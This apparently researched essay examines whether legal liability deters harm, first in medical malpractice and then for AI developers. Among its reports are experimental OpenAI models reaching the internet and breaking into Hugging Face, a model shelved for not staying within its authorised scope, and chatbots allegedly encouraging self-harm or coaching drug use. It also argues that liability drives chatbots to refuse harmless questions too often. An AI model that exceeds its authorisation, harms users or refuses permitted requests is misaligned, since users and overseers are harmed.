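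The cases left for trial therefore cluster around the legal standard. As both sides get better at predicting the result, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%, wherever the standard lies. Suppose a state makes it easier to prove malpractice. Cases that used to be close become easy wins for patients and settle, while cases that used to be hopeless become close and go to trial. The win rate could stay at 50%, as it could if hospitals injured half as many patients. Priest and Klein concluded that one cannot infer anything about the legal standard from the win rate.

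That conclusion assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake, predict the outcome equally well, and settle whenever some settlement would suit both. It also assumes that their predictions are very accurate. Priest and Klein thought they were, because only about 1% of American disputes reached trial and they assumed that the other 99% settled. Later research found that judges dispose of many cases before trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and note that in other countries it is often 20% or lower.

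Malpractice fits the assumptions badly, because losing also damages a doctor's reputation, and the doctor usually knows more than the patient about what went wrong. If the patient offers to settle for a fixed sum, doctors who know they were at fault will tend to accept and those who believe they did nothing wrong will tend to fight, so patients will lose most trials. Studdert and Mello found a low win rate for patients. Either the doctors' better information or their greater stake in winning could be the cause, and we can't tell which from the win rate.

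Most studies of other kinds of lawsuit also find win rates that differ from 50%. The economist Joel Waldfogel found rates close to 50% where few cases went to trial, as the model predicts, and rates far from 50% where many did. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue tested whether the win rate reflects the quality of cases. They expected more weak employment discrimination suits during recessions, when people who lose a job struggle to find another. Plaintiffs won a smaller share of cases in recessions, so the win rate did reflect case quality to some extent.

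The broader claim that tried cases are unrepresentative has held up better, but the direction of the bias varies. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases the parties had fought and only 37% in those they had tried to settle, the reverse of the malpractice pattern. A study of New York City injury suits found almost no difference in value between settlements and trials. Even if researchers know the direction of the bias and correct for it, they learn more about the disputes patients bring than about the injuries liability prevented.

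### Military patients who cannot sue

Researchers measure prevention by comparing patients whose doctors face different liability. The US Military Health System allows an unusually clear comparison because active-duty personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, while their dependents, retirees and any patient treated at a civilian hospital can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how doctors behave when their patients cannot sue.

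Hospitals on and off base may differ in ways unrelated to liability. Frakes and Gruber therefore measured how much less care active-duty patients received on base than off, and subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in either place. If the differences were 12% and 7%, for example, immunity from lawsuits would account for five percentage points. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to hospitals they could sue.

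NBER's summary of the research, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), reports that the data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. These patients also had 22% less diagnostic testing. The economists, Frakes and Gruber, found no sign that they were more likely to die or return to hospital, but do not consider this conclusive.

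Doctors, then, do respond to the threat of a lawsuit, but the response looks largely like defensive medicine. Doctors practice defensive medicine when, to avoid blame, they provide care that does the patient little good or refuse to perform a risky but useful procedure.

The 5% figure may be too low because military doctors see both patients who can sue and patients who cannot, and may treat them the same way out of habit. The figure may also not apply elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely to receive a salary and active-duty patients are healthier than most people.

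### Damage caps and patient safety

Many American states have capped noneconomic damages, which juries award for pain and suffering. If large awards make hospitals careful, these caps should make them less careful. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found evidence that they do. They compared the change in patient safety in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with the change in states that had not. Safety, measured by a set of official indicators that count adverse events in hospitals, generally fell after the caps.

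Needleman, a UCLA researcher quoted in Medical Xpress (2022), estimates that preventable adverse events increased by 16%, based on what he considers the most detailed research. A passage quoted in the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Medical Malpractice “Caps” Can Harm Patient Safety and Increase Health Care Costs* describes a gradual rise in most indicators. This could reflect a slow relaxation of care, or some other trend that set the five states apart from the rest. Hospitals that feared lawsuits less may also have recorded complications more openly.

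Most other studies have found nothing like this. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Of the twelve studies that used measures such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found a significant one in some analyses.

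As with research on the death penalty, finding no association does not prove there is no effect. The studies also measured different things. According to the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022), only 18 of the 37 examined changes in liability law, and eight of those looked only at childbirth. An editorial published with the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warns that pooling legal changes with measures such as claims and insurance premiums may have biased the findings towards no effect.

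Courtemanche and Garuccio review more than 100 pieces of evidence and conclude that caps reduce the use of many services without making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in lower liability, funded the review. It had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared in January 2026. Their conclusion about patients is also stronger than the underlying studies support. Among studies outside childbirth that followed changes in the law over time, two found fewer accidental deaths after caps, two (including Zabinski and Black's) found harm, and the others found no clear change.

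### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement comes partly from treating all responses to liability as the same. A doctor compares their own costs with their own risk of a lawsuit, and both can differ greatly from what matters to patients. In the invented example below, the patient's health insurer pays for most of the scan, while the hospital pays for the safety check.

| Per patient | Extra scan | Extra safety check |
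|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $100 | $500 |
| Total cost | $400 | $50 |
| Cost to the doctor or hospital | $5 | $50 |
| Expected liability avoided | $20 | $20 |
| Worth doing? | No | Yes |
| Done because of liability? | Yes | No |

Liability leads the hospital to do the wasteful scan but not the useful check. Abolishing liability would cut spending by $400 per patient and add $100 of harm, which a study might easily miss. This resembles what Frakes and Gruber found. If the expected liability for skipping the check rose to $60, the hospital would do the check too, and liability would then prevent serious injuries. Evidence of defensive medicine therefore does not rule out some deterrence of negligence, and a small effect on patients does not mean that doctors ignore the law.

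The studies also measure different outcomes. Frakes and Gruber examined deaths and readmissions, many of which have nothing to do with a doctor's mistakes. Zabinski and Black found an increase in certain non-fatal events but no clear effect on deaths, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Insurance makes damage caps a weak test of whether liability deters. Most doctors carry malpractice insurance, so the insurer pays the damages, but the doctor still loses time, suffers stress and may suffer damage to their reputation. A cap lowers the largest payments but leaves most of these personal harms in place. Donohue and Ho, in *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims*, studied states that adopted caps between 1991 and 2004 and found no evidence that the number of claims changed, although several other studies found that it fell. A doctor who is as likely as before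 to face a lawsuit has little reason to behave differently. Military immunity is a much larger change because it removes the lawsuit.

Insurance premiums could restore some of the incentive, but only if careless doctors pay more than careful ones. If an insurer charges every surgeon in a state the same premium, a surgeon who takes more care saves almost nothing. A hospital that pays its own losses has a stronger reason to respond to liability. This may be why Zabinski and Black found effects on hospital safety, while studies of individual treatment decisions often found none.

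Courtemanche and Garuccio find that caps on damages increase the supply of doctors in some places, which can help patients. If a cap makes hospitals slightly less careful but brings in more surgeons, the two effects could cancel out, and a study of death rates would find no change even though deterrence had weakened.

Changes to the legal standard of care may matter more than changes to damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, found evidence that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. The gains came in areas where quality had been low, as one would expect if doctors elsewhere already met the new standard. They found no decline in quality after states capped damages.

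Another test is whether safety improves again when states repeal their caps, as it should if caps made hospitals less careful. The American Medical Association (AMA), which campaigns for limits on liability, highlights a 2025 study in *Health Economics* that found malpractice premiums jumped after repeal. Repeal therefore seems to raise the cost of liability. Whether it also makes patients safer depends on how much of that cost falls on the people who could prevent the injuries.

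## Liability for AI developers: what claims and settlements leave out

Malpractice researchers can check lawsuits against decades of hospital records. For AI chatbots, prominent lawsuits over harm date back only to 2024, and the companies hold most of the records that might show how many injuries never led to a suit.

Megan Garcia filed one of the first wrongful-death lawsuits against an AI developer in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She sued Character.AI, which runs an app where people talk to invented characters. The company has since stopped minors from chatting freely with its bots, agreed to settle with Garcia and four other families, and filed for bankruptcy. A supporter of liability could cite the new limits on minors as a success, though a critic could reply that they came only after children had died.

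### Who can sue, and for what

Liability is separate from the fines in the EU AI Act, which punish developers for breaking safety rules even if nobody was hurt. Liability makes a developer compensate someone who was hurt, even if the developer broke no specific safety rule.

| Law or bill | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US negligence and product liability | Lets injured people seek damages | In force, mostly as state law |
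| California's AB 316 | Stops developers from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Makes producers of defective software liable without proof of fault | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault caused harm | Withdrawn in 2025 |
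| AI LEAD Act | Would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 |
| RISE Act | Would shield developers from some suits over AI tools used by professionals, if they publish technical information | Introduced in the US Senate in June 2025 |

The two Senate bills would move liability in opposite directions. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

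In the United States, someone who sues a developer for negligence must show that carelessness caused the injury. A product liability suit usually alleges that the product's design was unsafe or that the developer failed to warn users. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* describes a suit from May 2026 that makes both product claims. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose at 19, allege that ChatGPT coached him on combining drugs. They also cite AB 316, which removes one defence but still lets OpenAI argue that ChatGPT did not cause the death.

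Under the revised EU directive, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Only individuals can claim, so if an AI agent attacked a company's servers, the company would have to rely on other law. In most countries, a producer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

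### The chatbot suits

Garcia alleged that Character.AI lacked safeguards to stop her son from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, and that it responded inadequately when he began expressing thoughts of self-harm. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

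No jury heard the case. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. The terms were not public. Google was a defendant because it had signed a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI and hired the founders, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

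OpenAI faces a larger number of suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports on two suits over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss one of them, ruling only on whether both could proceed at the same time. A court had already joined the other suit with a dozen more cases against OpenAI.

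In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. The suits include claims of negligence, product liability, wrongful death and encouragement of suicide, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). None of the rulings described here decides whether a chatbot caused a death.

State governments have also sued AI developers. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* mentions suits by Kentucky and Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania's concerns a bot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. California sued OpenAI over an attack in July 2026 in which experimental models reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that California accuses OpenAI of inadequate security and of misleading the public.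 OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem all major laboratories face.

### Why did the companies change their products?

Several changes followed legal action, but other pressures were present each time.

| Change | Legal action beforehand | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends free chat for under-18s, autumn 2025 | Garcia's suit a year earlier, then several others | Regulators' questions, new state laws, public outcry |
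| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT, September 2025 | The Raine suit a month earlier | Scrutiny from parents and lawmakers |
| Character.AI removes Disney characters, 2025 | A letter from Disney demanding it | Hope of doing business with Disney |
| Character.AI leaves under-18 accounts out of its sale, December 2026 | States' objections in bankruptcy court | Public concern about children's data |

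None of the four is general deterrence, because someone had already complained each time. But a change that follows a suit can still be a response to the threat of damages. A developer cannot undo the first injury, so its main legal reason to make the product safer is to avoid the next claim. American courts generally do not accept a later safety measure as proof of earlier negligence, so the change does little harm to the developer's defence in the current case.

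The timing of Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors suggests that Garcia's suit was not the only cause. The company announced the ban a year after she sued, in the same month that California enacted new rules for companion chatbots. The company's announcement acknowledged questions about how teenagers should interact with the technology, as Duffy notes, but that wording is consistent with every explanation in the table.

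The lawsuits may also have influenced Character.AI indirectly, through legislation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), they prompted California politicians to pass the new bills. If Character.AI acted because of those bills, the suits contributed to its decision even if it did not fear damages. In that case, its response would not be evidence that higher damages would make developers more careful.

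It is just as unclear whether a lawsuit prompted OpenAI's parental controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI introduced them after the Raine suit. But a month is a short time to design such a feature, so OpenAI may have started before the suit. A plan dated before the suit would show that the suit wasn't why OpenAI started, but not whether OpenAI had expected to be sued or whether the suit made it move faster.

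The Disney letter is the clearest of the four. Disney made a specific demand, and Character.AI removed the characters named in the letter, such as Elsa and Darth Vader. Like a target that gives in to a threat of sanctions, the company conceded before Disney had to sue. The dispute would not appear in a count of lawsuits, and it became public only because the letter did. But it concerned copyright, and Disney can afford to sue over every character. A family that suspects a chatbot of harming a child has much less money and a harder case to prove.

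Later injuries don't show that the changes were ineffective. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a death in April 2026, months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. The family alleges that ChatGPT had his age and alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life, 23 days before he died. If that is true, the safeguards failed him, but one lawsuit cannot show how often they fail.

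### What settlements and counts of claims hide

A confidential settlement hides how much the developer paid, so other developers have to guess what a similar case would cost them, and they may guess too high or too low. The settlement may also require a change to the product, which outsiders could mistake for a voluntary precaution. And because the settlement ends the case, the public may never see the internal documents that a trial would have revealed.

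The number of suits is a poor guide to the number of injuries, for the reasons that apply to malpractice claims. The number of suits also depends on a small group of lawyers. One firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, represented the plaintiffs in all five of the settled Character.AI cases and also represents the Habib family. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. The eight states coordinated, shared counsel and filed complaints with long identical passages, so the 13 complaints are much weaker evidence of a sudden increase in harm than 13 families independently finding a lawyer would be.

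More people also use chatbots each year, and each suit that survives a motion to dismiss encourages others. The number of claims could therefore rise while the risk per user falls. If a chatbot injured one user in a million last year and one in two million this year, but its users tripled, injuries would rise by 50%.

Precautions leave even less evidence than injuries. If a developer's lawyers recommend deleting a companion character that encourages self-harm, their advice is probably privileged, so a court would not normally make the company disclose it. Researchers therefore often cannot get the documents that would best show that liability worked.

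No count of claims will include OpenAI's decision about a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, a rare case in which a developer's restraint became public. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests in which it did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do.

Liability may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. The company already faced more than a dozen suits over ChatGPT, and if it had released a model that failed its own tests, anyone the model harmed could have used the results to argue that OpenAI was reckless. But a company with complete legal immunity might have shelved the model too, to protect its customers and reputation, to avoid new regulation, or because its staff thought the release was wrong. The test results show what OpenAI learned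 about the model, but not which of these reasons led the company to shelve it. California didn't sue over the Hugging Face attack until November, so that suit cannot have been the reason, although OpenAI may have expected something like it.

Evidence such as a memo weighing the likely claims before the decision, or an insurer's refusal to cover the release, could support the liability explanation. Without such evidence, the decision shows that developers sometimes hold back, but the reason remains unknown.

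### Why a quiet decade proves little

Chatbot injuries are common enough to produce dozens of lawsuits. There are no claims to count for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI system shutting down a country's power grid for weeks. Someone might argue that ten years without such a catastrophe would show that the law was working.

Suppose that liability cuts the yearly risk of a catastrophe, r, from 1% to 0.5%, and that each year is independent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then (1 − r)¹⁰.

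| Yearly risk | No catastrophe in ten years | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (liability has no effect) | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5% (liability halves the risk) | 95% | 5% |

A decade without a catastrophe is very likely whether or not liability has halved the risk. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally probable should end such a decade about 51% confident that liability had halved the risk, and would need nearly 220 years without a catastrophe to reach 75%. A decade with at least one catastrophe is about twice as likely at the higher risk, so after such a decade the same person should still think there was a one in three chance that liability had halved it.

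A drop in the annual risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% is very hard to detect, but if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the reduction is worth $5 billion a year.

The calculation also generously assumes that the risk stays constant for a decade. AI systems change so quickly that ten quiet years with one generation of models would be weak evidence about the risk from the next.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

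Rare catastrophes make liability less effective as well as harder to measure. A developer expects to pay only for harm that leaves it solvent and its victims able to sue, so once a disaster exceeds those limits, further harm costs the developer nothing extra.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes an accident that could have been much worse. These damages would reflect the larger risk the developer took, so the developer would pay for the danger of a catastrophe before one happened.

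Suppose a release has probability q of causing a catastrophe that costs H, and probability m of causing a smaller accident that leads to a successful suit. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe, punitive damages in that suit would have to be

D = qH / m.

If q is one in 10,000 and H is $10 trillion, the expected cost is $1 billion. If the smaller accident has a 10% chance of happening, the court would have to award $10 billion. A developer that foresaw this would treat the release as though it cost $1 billion, and would delay it if the delay cost less.

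Weil's proposal is attractive because courts would not need to know which precautions work. The developer would choose them and pay for the risk that remains, whereas a regulator has to write rules for a technology that developers understand better. The proposal could also produce better evidence, since smaller accidents should be more frequent than catastrophes.

However, the award depends on q, which nobody can measure well. If the court's estimate is ten times too high, so are the damages. American law also restricts punitive damages. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil wants to relax, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In the example, an accident that did $1 million of harm would lead to punitive damages of 10,000 times that amount.

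The proposal also works only if dangerous systems tend to cause smaller accidents first. If a system is likely to behave well until it can do enormous damage, m is close to zero and the developer may never face the suit that was supposed to deter it.

### Firms that cannot pay

Weil's $10 billion award would not fully deter a developer with $2 billion in assets. With a 10% chance of the accident, it would expect to lose $200 million rather than $1 billion. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. If the firm's assets are A, the condition for a precaution to pay off, which was B < (p₀ − p₁)L for a hospital that pays for all the harm it causes, becomes

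B < (p₀ − p₁) × min(L, A).

Character.AI is an example of how small A can be. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, as CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports. In December, it agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to license technology to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the first bid at over $32 million, including non-cash payment.

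Suppose a company with $45 million in assets could spend $1 million on a precaution that halves a 1% yearly risk of $1 billion in harm. The precaution would prevent $5 million of expected harm each year but save the company only $225,000, because the company can't lose more than its assets, so it would not pay for the precaution.

Assets can also leave a company before the injured people are paid. Disney hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and is expected to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times what it offered for the licence, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Much of the company's value may have been in its staff, and the salaries Disney pays them do not go to the families who sued Character.AI. The judge did not approve the liability releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, so a court may still consider them separately.

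In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposes to sell its assets free of existing claims, as bankruptcy law often allows. If the court agrees, the buyer can run the same app without paying for the earlier injuries. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reported in October that the settlements with the five families were neither final nor paid. The sale was also still uncertain in early December, when state attorneys general asked to delay the hearing by a week (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026).

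Character.AI's bankruptcy is poor evidence that liability destroys AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes it to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

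A wealthier defendant can restore some of the incentive. Bankruptcy does not automatically end the families' claims against Google. If companies that fund or license a risky product expect to share the liability, they have reason to insist on precautions. Weil suggests requiring developers to carry insurance. The insurer would have money at risk and could refuse to cover a careless developer.

### Proving causation, and the risk of over-caution

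Even a solvent developer pays only if the plaintiff proves that the developer's system caused the harm. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show that this is more likely than not. Suppose 100 heavy users of a chatbot would die by suicide each year in any case, and the chatbot causes another 50 suicides. If the families had only these statistics, each could show a one in three chance that the chatbot was responsible. All 150 would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 50 deaths its chatbot caused.

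Suppose the chatbot causes 110 additional deaths. Each of the 210 families could show a 52% chance that the chatbot caused their relative's death, so all of them would win. The developer would pay for 210 deaths, nearly twice as many as it caused. The legal standard can therefore deter too little when a product is moderately dangerous and too much when it is slightly more dangerous.

Chat logs can record what a user said and how the chatbot replied. A family would rarely have such a record if their child had confided in a friend. The logs make it easier to judge whether the chatbot behaved badly, but they cannot show what the user would have done without it.

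The opposite concern is that liability makes developers too cautious, as it does some doctors. CNA's report on the Nelson suit cites OpenAI's figure that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. A family can sue if the chatbot gives one of these people dangerous advice, but has almost no claim if it refuses a harmless question and the person misses a useful warning. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore make its chatbot refuse too often.

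Character.AI's ban may have had similar drawbacks. It presumably protected some teenagers from harm, but others lost something they enjoyed or found helpful. Teenagers who only lost access will not appear in any lawsuit, so court records cannot show whether the ban did more good than harm. The ban may still have been right, since even a small risk of a child's death could justify removing a form of entertainment.

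### Better evidence than claims

Insurance terms can show how liability affects developers before anyone is hurt. If an insurer charges less for chatbots with age checks, and developers add age checks when that discount appears, liability is a likely cause. A premium also gives a rough estimate of risk. If the insurer expects to make a profit, a company that pays $2 million a year for $100 million of cover probably faces less than a 2% yearly chance of losing the full amount.

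Insurance premiums reflect what courts make developers pay, which may be far less than the harm. Insurers may also withdraw when they can't estimate a risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion gives a wealthy developer more reason to be careful, since it will have to pay damages itself, but has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt anyway.

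Near misses are more frequent than catastrophes, so a change in their number is easier to detect. California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. If near misses fell from 40 a year to 20 after a new liability law, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. The drop would suggest a lower risk of catastrophe if near misses and catastrophes have the same causes.

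Liability can also discourage reporting. Suppose 40 near misses occur each year and developers report half of them. After a new law, lawyers warn developers that a report could become evidence in court, and developers report only a quarter. The count falls from 20 to 10, although 40 near misses still occur. Aviation regulators in the United States reduce this problem by waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. A similar rule for AI developers would make the count more reliable, but if developers feared damages, the waiver would have to cover private lawsuits too.

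Internal documents are the most direct evidence of motive. Nelson's parents allege that OpenAI skipped safety tests and rushed out a model to keep up with competitors. Documents from the time could confirm or refute this, and could show whether anyone mentioned the risk of a lawsuit. Documents that emerge in court come from companies that were sued, so they will contain more failures of deterrence than successes. To learn about the successes, a researcher would need documents from developers that nobody sued. Employees may also avoid writing down their doubts if they know a court might read their messages.

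When states change their laws at different times, researchers can compare outcomes between states, as they did with malpractice. This is harder with AI because developers usually offer the same model everywhere. If OpenAI made ChatGPT safer worldwide because of a California law, users in Texas would benefit equally, and a comparison of the two states would show no effect. The comparison works better for features that a company can switch on in one place, such as age checks or alerts to parents.

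The revised EU directive applies only to products marketed after 9 December 2026, which allows a comparison of releases before and after that date. A developer worried about the new rules would have a reason to release a product by the deadline. A cluster of releases just before it, in Europe but not elsewhere, would suggest that developers take the directive seriously, though it would also mean that the directive's first measurable effect was to speed up releases.
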